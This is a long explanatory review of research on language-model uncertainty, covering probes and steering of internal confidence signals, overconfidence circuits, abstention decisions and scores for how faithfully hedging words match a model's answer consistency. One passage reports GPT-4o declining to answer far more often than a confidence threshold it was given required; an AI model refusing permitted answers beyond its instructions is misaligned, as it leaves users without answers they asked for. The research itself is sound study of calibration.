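Token probabilities take no extra computation, but some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series, don't provide them. Tao and colleagues also report no token-probability results for Claude, DeepSeek or OpenAI's earlier o-series. Sampling works with any model that returns text, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer, and each sample from a reasoning model may include long hidden reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that asking a model for a confidence range takes about as much computation as asking for a single percentage, and generally less than the sampling methods.

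Some researchers have tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy, which matched the performance of earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples on average. Other researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations while it processes a single answer. *SEReDeEP* reports a loss of only about 10% of precision with this method, but the probes require access to the model's internals.

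## Does a model register its uncertainty before anyone asks?

If a probe can predict from a single answer how divided a model's other answers would be, the network must hold some information about its uncertainty without being asked. This doesn't establish whether the network uses that information, or whether the confidence it states when asked comes from it. Researchers have started to test both by changing the internal states of models whose weights are public. Their results suggest that a judgment resembling confidence is already in place when an answer ends, before anyone asks for a rating. This judgment seems to reflect how committed the model is to the answer more than whether the answer is right.

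### Reading and changing a network's state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at each token is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and the next layer updates them by adding its own output. A layer can also use information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but never from later ones. Researchers often treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A property such as confidence may correspond to a direction in that space, with the point moving along it as confidence rises.

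A probe is a small model, usually just a weighted sum of the activations, that researchers train to read such a property. A successful probe shows that the information is present. It doesn't show that the network uses it. The wear on a car's tyres shows roughly how far the car has gone, yet the odometer doesn't get its reading from the tyres. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and watch the output. They mostly do this in two ways:

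- *Steering.* They subtract the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. If stated confidence rises, the direction has a causal role.
- *Patching.* They copy activations from one run into another. If the output moves towards that of the first run, later computation depends on what the copied activations contain.

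### Confidence stored with the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used these methods to decide between two accounts of where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model might compute it only when asked, or it might compute it while answering, store it and retrieve it later. The team, from Google DeepMind, mostly tested Gemma 3 27B, one of the company's open models, on trivia questions.

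The prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to pick one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model can't attend to later text, so its processing of the line break can't depend on the request. If information about confidence is already present at the line break and affects the later rating, that favours the view that the model stores its confidence before anyone asks for it.

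Steering at the line break changed the rating. The team steered with the difference between the average activations of two groups of correct answers, the 25 with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering also worked at the colon just before the rating, but in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the information travels from the line break to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, where the network produces the answer's first word.

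For the patching test, the team blanked out the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions. The model then gave its lowest rating to answers it had rated highly. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token brought back none. Most of the loss remained, so the line break is probably only one part of the mechanism.

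Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break stores a judgment about the answer or only the answer itself by moving its activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the model's rating of an answer it had rated highly, and activations from a high-confidence question raised a low rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activations must have carried some information about confidence.

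Finally, they traced the judgment's route by cutting attention links, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the link from the final colon to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than cutting a link to an irrelevant token. Cutting the link from the colon to the line break changed it in about 21%. Cutting the link from the line break to the answer changed it in about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. The judgment seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

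With the longer prompt, the information followed a less clear path. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer's last token changed half of the ratings, but only 20% changed when the line break could still attend to it. Much of the information therefore passed through the line break, though the model could still form some of its judgment after the request.

The stored judgment isn't a simple copy of the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, the ratings the model gave when the request came at the start of the prompt explained 40%.

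The team takes this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But what the ratings add may be partly error, since average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The six summaries also leave out agreement among repeated answers, which is the usual estimate of intrinsic confidence and might explain more of the ratings than token probabilities do.

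The same experiments illustrate why a probe alone is not enough to show that a model uses the information the probe detects. Probes could read both confidence and correctness at the token after the line break, but steering and patching there had no effect.

The main result held with a 0 to 100 scale, with maths and exam questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, where steering had a weaker effect. It also mostly held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. Overwriting the line break's activations with an average disrupted the ratings in Gemma but not in Magistral. Probes detected confidence information throughout Magistral's reasoning, especially near the end, so its ratings probably didn't depend on the line break alone.

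The team did not test whether small changes in the wording of the request matter. In the tests, the model also reads back an answer from an earlier run, after an opening line that introduces it as an answer the model gave before. The team treats this as equivalent to writing the answer because activations depend only on the preceding text, but an ordinary chat has no such opening line, so the preceding text is different. Strictly, the tests show only that the model rates an answer on reading it back, before the request for a rating.

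### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stored judgment could still be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) looked separately for information about each in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, another only to rate its chance of solving it, and a third to do both. Miao and Ungar read the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

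Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the share that were right. When the Qwen2.5 7B base model was prompted only to solve the question, a single direction in its activations had a 0.80 correlation with that share. As with P(IK), this correlation may partly reflect how hard a question is for any model. A second direction, taken from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, predicted the confidence the model would state.

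The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so these two were about as aligned as would be expected by chance.

Perpendicular directions can still give correlated predictions, so Miao and Ungar compared sets of several directions for accuracy and for stated confidence. The connection between the two was weak. The strongest correlation they found was 0.40, and removing ten accuracy directions left the probe for stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

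The connection also depended on the prompt. The comparison across prompts used simpler directions, each the difference between the average activations when confidence or accuracy was high and when it was low. When the model only had to rate itself, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to +0.26. When it had to rate itself and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the direction for high stated confidence pointed away from the direction for high accuracy.

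Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that activations reflecting effort push the rating up on hard problems. The name is a little misleading, because their joint prompt asks for the rating first and they read the activations before the model has produced any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem, or some other difference in wording, must have reversed the relation.

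They then used the accuracy direction to correct the rating. For each question, a probe forecasts how often the model will be right. A curve fitted on other questions shows how much steering would make the model state that figure on average. The model then rates the question under that amount of steering, in a separate run from the one in which it solves it. Miao and Ungar averaged 50 such ratings per maths problem:

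| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Calibration error fell by a factor of 3 to 11. The method aims for a stated confidence equal to the share of right answers, so this is an improvement in calibration as defined earlier, although the paper's title mentions faithfulness. If the model always gets a question wrong, the target is 0, no matter how consistent its answers are.

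The result depends mostly on the probe, because steering only makes the model repeat the probe's figure. A developer could show users that figure directly. Steering does show that the direction for stated confidence has a causal effect on the model's ratings. On maths problems, it could move Mistral's average rating from 23% to 99%. Directions from base models also worked on their post-trained versions, and in Llama the strongest downward steering lowered the average from 88% to 11%. Post-training therefore leaves at least part of this mechanism in place.

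### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence ratings to particular components of the network. They had 3-billion-parameter assistants from the Qwen and Llama families answer a factual question and then rate the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it in the prompt with the true one and measured how much the network's tendency to give high ratings rather than low ones changed. They focused on cases where that tendency fell sharply, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the fall.

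About 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect by themselves. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

In a control experiment on Qwen, when the model had answered wrongly, its ratings depended on whether the prompt contained its own answer, and hardly at all on whether the answer was true. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model answered "architect". The researchers also tried the correct answer, "politician", along with "political leader", the plausible but wrong "priest", and the unrelated "board game". Across many questions, true answers lowered the preference for high ratings by 8.5 on the scale of the network's raw scores, plausible wrong answers by 7.7 and unrelated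 ones by 8.7. This rules out the explanation that the true answer lowered the ratings by exposing the mistake.

Weakening or overwriting ten of the components made the ratings much better calibrated. On questions about people and things, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. The gains on exam questions were smaller. Part of the improvement may come from lowering every rating. In Llama, a milder intervention gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161). This suggests that the stronger intervention made the ratings somewhat worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

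Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve to the stated figures without changing the network, had a lower ECE than Zhao and colleagues' interventions in all four comparisons they ran. They present the interventions mainly as evidence about the mechanism, which seems right.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Probes on the model's internal state just after an answer predicted with high accuracy whether it would later abstain. That state tracked the later decision more closely than it tracked correctness, and the model's stated confidence conveyed only part of the information in it.

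### Acting on confidence

Nobody asks for a confidence rating in an ordinary chat, so an internal state that affected only ratings would hardly matter there. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence also affects the decision to answer. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to decline.

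GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, calculated from its token probabilities, predicted which questions it would decline to answer in the second. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence reduced the chance of declining by about 12 points. The question's difficulty, its wording and the ease of finding relevant outside knowledge were much weaker predictors. Confidence ratings in words also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. However, these ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

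The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, it declined to answer 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

The 67% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers measured the change in confidence as a shift of probability from the "decline" option to the real answers, and Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so this measure was bound to account for much of the decision. The steering does show that a direction in the network controls whether Gemma answers. The first-round measurements are better evidence that this direction represents confidence, because the researchers took them when the models had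 no option to decline.

Gemma used its confidence to decide which questions to answer, but it wasn't good at choosing the ones it would get right. Its accuracy was 59.2% when steering left it answering only a third of the questions, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%. A probe on its activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that internal confidence drives the decision to abstain, but that the model has no privileged access to which answers are correct.

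The models also applied their own standards when the researchers told them to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time even at a threshold of 46%.

### Signals about words and names

Other mechanisms operate on single tokens rather than whole answers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons change the model's confidence in the next token without changing which token is most likely.

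Entropy neurons work through a step called layer normalisation. Just before the network turns its activations into token scores, it rescales them together to a standard overall size. An entropy neuron makes the activations larger in directions that barely affect any token's score, so the rescaling shrinks them in every other direction, which reduces the differences between the scores. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the scores shrink to 1 and 0, the probabilities become 73% and 27%.

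This lets the network hedge, which reduces the training penalty when the leading token is wrong. But the hedging applies to tokens, so it has the same limits as token probabilities.

Some components respond to names instead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that leads the model to say it can't answer. The circuit is active by default, and features that respond to familiar people and things switch it off. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports directions in a model's activations that distinguish entities it can recall facts about from ones it can't. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones.

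A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact a user wants. The engineer's name might appear often enough in the training data to switch off the default refusal even if the birth year never did, and Anthropic's researchers suspect that many hallucinations arise this way. Here the network does register something like uncertainty before it answers, and this affects ordinary replies. But the signal applies to the subject of the question and gives little indication of whether a particular claim about it is right.

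### Whether the main findings conflict

The work on stored confidence suggests that a rating has a real source inside the network. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that stated confidence has little to do with the network's information about accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* combines them, along with the work on overconfidence circuits, into one diagnosis, which is that the internal signal exists but the model fails to put it into words faithfully. That describes Miao and Ungar's findings better than it describes Gemma, where the stored judgment did reach the rating. The two experiments also differed in almost every respect:

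| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Gemma 3 27B, post-trained | Mainly base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| What the model rates | An answer in the prompt | Its chance of solving a problem it hasn't yet tried |
| Where they read the activations | The line break after the answer | The end of the prompt, before any answer |
| What they tried to predict | Mainly the rating | The rating, and accuracy over 50 answers |

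Both findings can be true. The 38% figure describes variation in the ratings, and that variation need not follow accuracy. The steering direction in Gemma came only from correct answers, so it can't be a simple marker of right and wrong. A rating could have a stable source inside the network and still be a bad guide to the truth if that source mostly reflects commitment. The answer-substitution test by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation, at least for confident mistakes in small models.

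Some disagreement remains about how much the stored judgment has to do with accuracy. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, well above chance and better than the nearly perpendicular directions would suggest. Gemma's size and post-training may explain the difference, or judging a finished answer may be easier than forecasting one.

A direct test would look for both directions at the line break, using the same model and prompt, and measure accuracy over repeated answers. If the directions were again perpendicular, the stored judgment would be mostly commitment. If they overlapped, Miao and Ungar's result would apply mainly to small models or to forecasts made before answering. Perpendicular directions seem somewhat more likely on present evidence. Neither result would settle whether a model can introspect, which requires different tests.

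### Getting the signal to a user

A developer who wants to show users an internal signal first has to decide what it should measure. The judgment at the line break is a natural candidate because the network already uses it. If that judgment mostly reflects commitment, though, displaying it would only show users the model's overconfidence more precisely, and a probe for accuracy would be more helpful. Like P(IK), such a probe needs an answer key for training and access to the network, so only the company that runs a closed model can add one. Once trained, the probe takes almost no extra compute, because the network computes the activations anyway.

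Finding the right place to read the signal is harder in real use than in these experiments. A trivia answer ends at an obvious point, but a long reply may make a dozen claims in one paragraph. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* points out that in reasoning models, the probability of the final answer token is nearly always close to its maximum, and the uncertainty is spread over the preceding reasoning. A probe would also have to work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on, and detecting an error after it has been made may require a different signal.

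The figure could go into a separate field next to the answer, or the developer could train the model to put it into words. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used the second method. Across questions, the change in stated confidence after training varied with the change in the model's internals, so the model had learned more than a format. The researchers caution that the resulting number has not been shown to be a calibrated probability of being right.

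For a short answer, a separate field would meet four of the five conditions for a first-class output once the developer turned it on by default. To meet the fifth, its label would have to name the quantity, such as "how often this model answers such questions correctly".

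## Do a model's words match its own uncertainty?

Chatbot users have to judge how sure a model is from its wording, because they don't see probe readings or repeated answers. "The engineer was born in 1961" and "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" make the same claim with different degrees of confidence. The wording is faithful if the confidence it expresses matches how consistently the model gives that answer. Most models score poorly on tests of this, and some of the better scores are less impressive than they look.

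### A score for one reply

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined the score that most later work uses. It compares two numbers for each assertion in a reply. One is intrinsic confidence, the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the assertion. The other is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the assertion on the strength of the wording alone. A second language model plays the reader. The score is

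faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

where the average runs over all the assertions in the reply. In the birth-year example, the model's intrinsic confidence in 1961 was 0.6. With invented but plausible values for decisiveness, four possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Decisiveness | Distance from 0.6 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The engineer was born in 1961." | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
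| "I'm 95% sure it was 1961." | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| "It was probably 1961, but I'm not certain." | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "I have no idea. Maybe 1961?" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Too much hedging lowers the score as much as too little, and the true birth year doesn't affect it. Because the score is an average, easy claims can also keep it high when the wording of another claim doesn't match the model's uncertainty. If the model says flatly that the engineer was Scottish and born in 1961, and it always gives the same nationality, the distances are 0 for nationality and 0.4 for birth year, so the reply scores 0.8.

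### Averaging over confidence levels

A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. On easy questions, where it might repeat itself 90% of the time, it would score 0.9 without conveying any doubt. To remove this advantage, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that never hedges gets about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95, for an overall score of 0.5.

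This is why researchers read 0.5 as a sign that a model's wording has no relation to its confidence. The reverse doesn't follow. Suppose a model gives every answer with the same decisiveness d, whatever its confidence. If its answers fill all ten bins, its cMFG is about

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

which is 0.5 for flat assertion (d = 1), 0.66 for a routine "I think" (d = 0.8) and 0.75 for a heavy hedge on everything (d = 0.5). Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, but a level picked evenly between 0 and 1 would score 0.67 on average. A cMFG between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore come from hedges that follow the model's confidence or from a fixed habit of hedging. To tell them apart, one has to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence from answer to answer.

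### What prompting gained

The 2024 experiments covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's first Gemini model. The questions came from Natural Questions and from PopQA, a set of questions about people and works, many of them obscure. The researchers left out ambiguous questions and sampled 20 more answers to each remaining question to estimate the models' confidence. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even though their answers often contradicted one another. Their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57.

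Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but its score fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included worked examples of good hedging. On Natural Questions, no score was above 0.59. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak correlation. The models were hedging some answers they gave consistently and asserting others they gave inconsistently.

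Asking a model to hedge could also change its answer. When the researchers asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, one unhedged reply was Harold Pinter, while the reply to the hedging prompt was "probably Alex van Warmerdam".

The exact figures from 2024 may be inaccurate because the model that judged decisiveness may have judged it differently from human readers. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) inserted common hedges into 300 answers and compared several judging methods with survey data on how people interpret those hedges. The 2024 method had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, compared with 0.67 for *MetaFaith*'s own method. The finding that models never hedged unless asked doesn't depend on fine judgments of decisiveness. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues still reported scores between 0.5 and 0.7 for typical state-of-the-art models, a range that using the same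 hedge in every answer could also produce.

*MetaFaith* is also the largest test so far, with 16 models and 10 datasets that range from trivia to maths. The models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without any request for uncertainty. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 with the short request that worked best for each model and dataset, though the wording of the request hardly mattered. The researchers also tried twelve more elaborate strategies on five of the models, including worked examples, personas and promised rewards. The best strategy for each model added 0.04 to 0.08.

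Some of the low scores are hard to interpret. If all ten bins contain answers, even the least faithful wording can't score below 0.25, because the scale limits how far an assertion can be from its confidence. But *MetaFaith* reports individual scores as low as 0.00, which means that some bins were empty. This also affects its claim that methods for calibrating confidence against the truth can damage faithfulness. One such method, which has the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, cut GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21, again below the minimum for ten filled bins. The method may well reduce faithfulness, but the size of the drop is doubtful.

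*MetaFaith* is named after its method, which adds a general instruction to every conversation. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write these instructions from a template inspired by human metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The best version describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. It raised average cMFG across all datasets by as much as 0.30 over no request and 0.24 over a simple one, with little loss of accuracy. Human annotators preferred its replies to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

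The researchers also tested the hedging advice without the description of self-awareness, on PopQA. A range in the table means that the instructions from the two writing models gave different averages:

| Model | Simple request | Hedging advice only | Advice and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
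| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging advice accounts for between half and just over three-quarters of the gain. The description of self-awareness adds to the gain in every model, though it isn't clear what it contributes. No score in the table is above 0.75, the score a model would get by hedging everything at the same middle level. The prompts may well have made hedges follow the models' confidence more closely, but they may have only made the models hedge more, and cMFG can't distinguish the two.

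### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

Decisiveness depends on how people understand a phrase, but a model might use the phrase differently. If it said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% consistent, a judge would call it unfaithful, but a user who knew the habit could still rely on the word. Liu and Cohan tested this more lenient standard on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they calculated a "marker internal confidence", which is the model's average intrinsic confidence over the sentences containing that phrase. If "it is likely" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its marker internal confidence is 0.8. They treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase too.

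Each phrase's meaning was fairly stable within a dataset. When the researchers used the average confidence that went with a phrase on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence on similar questions, they were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a phrase that went with a confidence of 0.8 on one kind of question could easily go with 0.55 on another.

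Part of the shift is related to how hard the questions are. In most of the models, the confidence behind a phrase was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6 in several models. "It is likely" therefore reflects more confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, and the user may not know which kind they have asked.

The phrases also differed little in confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their confidences was only 8% to 29% of the average. For GPT-5 it was 16%, so phrases with an average confidence of 0.8 would typically lie about 0.13 from that average. Larger models used phrases more consistently, but with smaller differences in confidence between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors on new datasets, 0.12, but its phrases differed so little in confidence that a small error was easy to achieve.

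The order of the phrases seemed more stable. In most models, phrases that ranked high on one dataset also ranked high on others, with rank correlations of about 0.7 or more. But much of this correlation came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, so for many models the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3 32B, although it stayed at about 0.78 in Qwen3 1.7B.

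This test also bears on the gains from metacognitive prompts. With these prompts, the spread among phrases shrank in all four models tested, from 29% to 13% of the average in Llama 3.1 8B and from 22% to 15% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the prompts had helped the models match their phrases to their confidence, we would expect the phrases to become easier to tell apart. The result fits better with the models learning to sound cautious in more varied ways.

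### Reasoning models and three measures of confidence

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, often full of remarks such as "wait" or "maybe". These remarks look like expressions of uncertainty, and readers may take them as such. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the decisiveness of each step in this reasoning and compared it with three estimates of the model's confidence:

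- *Token probabilities.* When the network strongly favours one token, the other leading candidates become very improbable. The estimate uses the average negative log probability of the leading candidates, which rises in that case.
- *Hidden states.* This estimate weights the token probabilities by how relevant the activations suggest each earlier part is to the present step. It also carries over some confidence from previous steps, so early doubts can lower later scores.
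- *Repeated sampling.* The researchers keep the question and the reasoning up to a given step, draw ten new continuations, and count how many are consistent with the original step. They do this for at most 20 steps per answer.

Two complete attempts at a maths problem may take different routes, leaving no matching steps to compare. The third method avoids this by fixing everything before a step, so the continuations share a starting point.

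The three estimates of confidence differed for the same reasoning. On competition maths, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1 had an average decisiveness of 0.83. Its average confidence was 0.91 by token probabilities, 0.76 by hidden states and 0.73 by sampling. The model therefore sounded less sure than its token probabilities suggested, but surer than its hidden states or sampling suggested. Overall, it was more faithful than the larger QwQ-32B by token probabilities and hidden states, but slightly less faithful by sampling.

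The scale of the first estimate is partly a convention, because the researchers divide the raw figure by 8 and cap it at 1. A different divisor would have changed the gap between words and confidence. Correlations are mostly unaffected by this choice, but they also differed between the two estimates. Across complete reasoning traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with token-based confidence but only 0.10 with sampling-based confidence. The 0.63 may partly reflect wording, which affects both decisiveness and token probabilities.

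These disagreements strengthen an objection to the whole approach, that agreement among samples may not measure what a model "believes". A network could strongly favor one answer and still produce others because the software picks tokens at random. In a long proof, it could produce a different next step when sampled again without being uncertain about the first one. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal independent of how researchers measure it. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues chose sampling for ordinary models partly because other estimates matched decisiveness poorly in early trials, but in reasoning models, sampling matched it worst.

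One option is to treat a model's stated confidence as a forecast of its behaviour rather than a report of its beliefs. For Yona and colleagues, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which anyone can check by asking again. A low faithfulness score then shows that the wording is a bad forecast, though it might still express some other internal state well. This reading seems good enough for short factual answers. It is less clear what a user would learn from a forecast about an individual step of reasoning, because a different step may lead to the same conclusion.

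Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary assistants with versions of the same models further trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The figures are for graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA dataset, with confidence estimated from hidden states:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
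| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Both models came to sound far more hesitant, even though their estimated confidence rose slightly. They had picked up the hesitant style of the solutions they imitated. The faithfulness scores here use a modified cMFG that avoids empty bins by averaging only over the confidence levels a model shows. This makes the estimates more stable, but a model that never hedges no longer scores 0.5 by default. If it is also always confident, it can score close to 1, which helps explain the ordinary assistants' high scores.

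Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. The DeepSeek-trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.79 on a set of expert questions, while Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model with the same base, scored 0.55. In that case, training on DeepSeek's solutions made the wording more decisive and lowered token-based confidence, so the wording and the confidence moved closer together.

The metacognitive prompts from *MetaFaith* had improved faithfulness in ordinary models. In the reasoning models, they improved accuracy but left average faithfulness about the same on all three estimates.

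*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) asked models for an answer and their confidence in it, and found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning. This held even when the other models were given more elaborate prompts, including a request for several candidate answers. Both this finding and that of Gani and colleagues can be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because this study compared stated confidence with correctness, while Gani and colleagues compared the tone of each step with the network's state at that step. A model could express hesitation that doesn't match its internal state while reasoning, and still state a well-calibrated confidence at the end.

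To get the better percentages, the researchers had to force several of the reasoning models to consider their confidence before answering, because the models rarely did so on their own. The result supports asking a reasoning model for a percentage after it has thought about the matter, but it gives much less reason to trust the times it says "maybe" while reasoning.

### Summarising the whole distribution

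A hedge on one answer leaves out the alternatives. If a model gives the engineer's birth year as 1961 six times and 1963 four times, "probably 1961, otherwise 1963" is more useful than "probably 1961". *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can produce such a summary of its own possible answers. Its example is a reply that gives Paris as the main city of France with 75% confidence and mentions Toulouse and Marseille as alternatives.

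To score a summary, they start from a condition for a perfect one. Someone who has read it should be able to predict the model's next answer exactly as well as someone who has read a large sample of its answers:

p(next answer | summary) = p(next answer | sampled answers)

The score, called SelfReflect, measures how far a real summary falls short of this:

1. Draw 50 answers from the model and get its summary.
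2. Draw another answer and hide one word.
3. Have a second model predict the hidden word from the summary, the question and the rest of the answer.
4. Have it predict the word again, with the 50 answers in place of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and average over many words, answers and questions.

If a summary contains only "1961", the second model will give too little probability to "1963" when that is the hidden word. If the summary adds a year the first model never gives, the second model's predictions will also differ from the first model's answers. A lower score is therefore better, and a summary has to include the alternatives and their relative likelihoods to get one.

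Kirchhof and colleagues tested the score on pairs of summaries whose quality they knew. It ranked a good summary above a factually altered one in 99.8% of cases, and above one that only left out some possibilities in 94.2%. A language model asked to rate the summaries directly rated the better one higher in 99.0% of cases on the first test but only 47.9% on the second, no better than guessing. Simple ratings by a judge model may therefore fail to detect that an accurate summary is incomplete.

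Even advanced reasoning models struggled to describe their own range of answers. They did much better when the researchers first sampled several answers from the model and then had it summarise them. The models' main difficulty is therefore accessing the distribution of their answers, rather than describing it. The successful summaries needed no self-knowledge, since any competent reader could have summarised the same answers.

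### Sensing a state or copying a style

A model could also score well on faithfulness without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues worry that a model might simply hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. This shortcut would often work, because models tend to give inconsistent answers about little-known people, and training on examples of good hedges could easily encourage it. The hesitant reasoning of the retrained Llama and Qwen models shows that models can learn to sound doubtful without their words reflecting real uncertainty.

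A simple test is to ask questions where the rarity of a name doesn't match the model's uncertainty. A model may give the same well-documented birth year every time for an obscure person but waver on an obscure detail about a famous one. If it used the shortcut of hedging on rare names, it would hedge on the birth year, whereas if it relied on its internal state, it would hedge on the detail. But a more elaborate shortcut might also pass this test, so researchers have looked for evidence that no clue in the question could explain.

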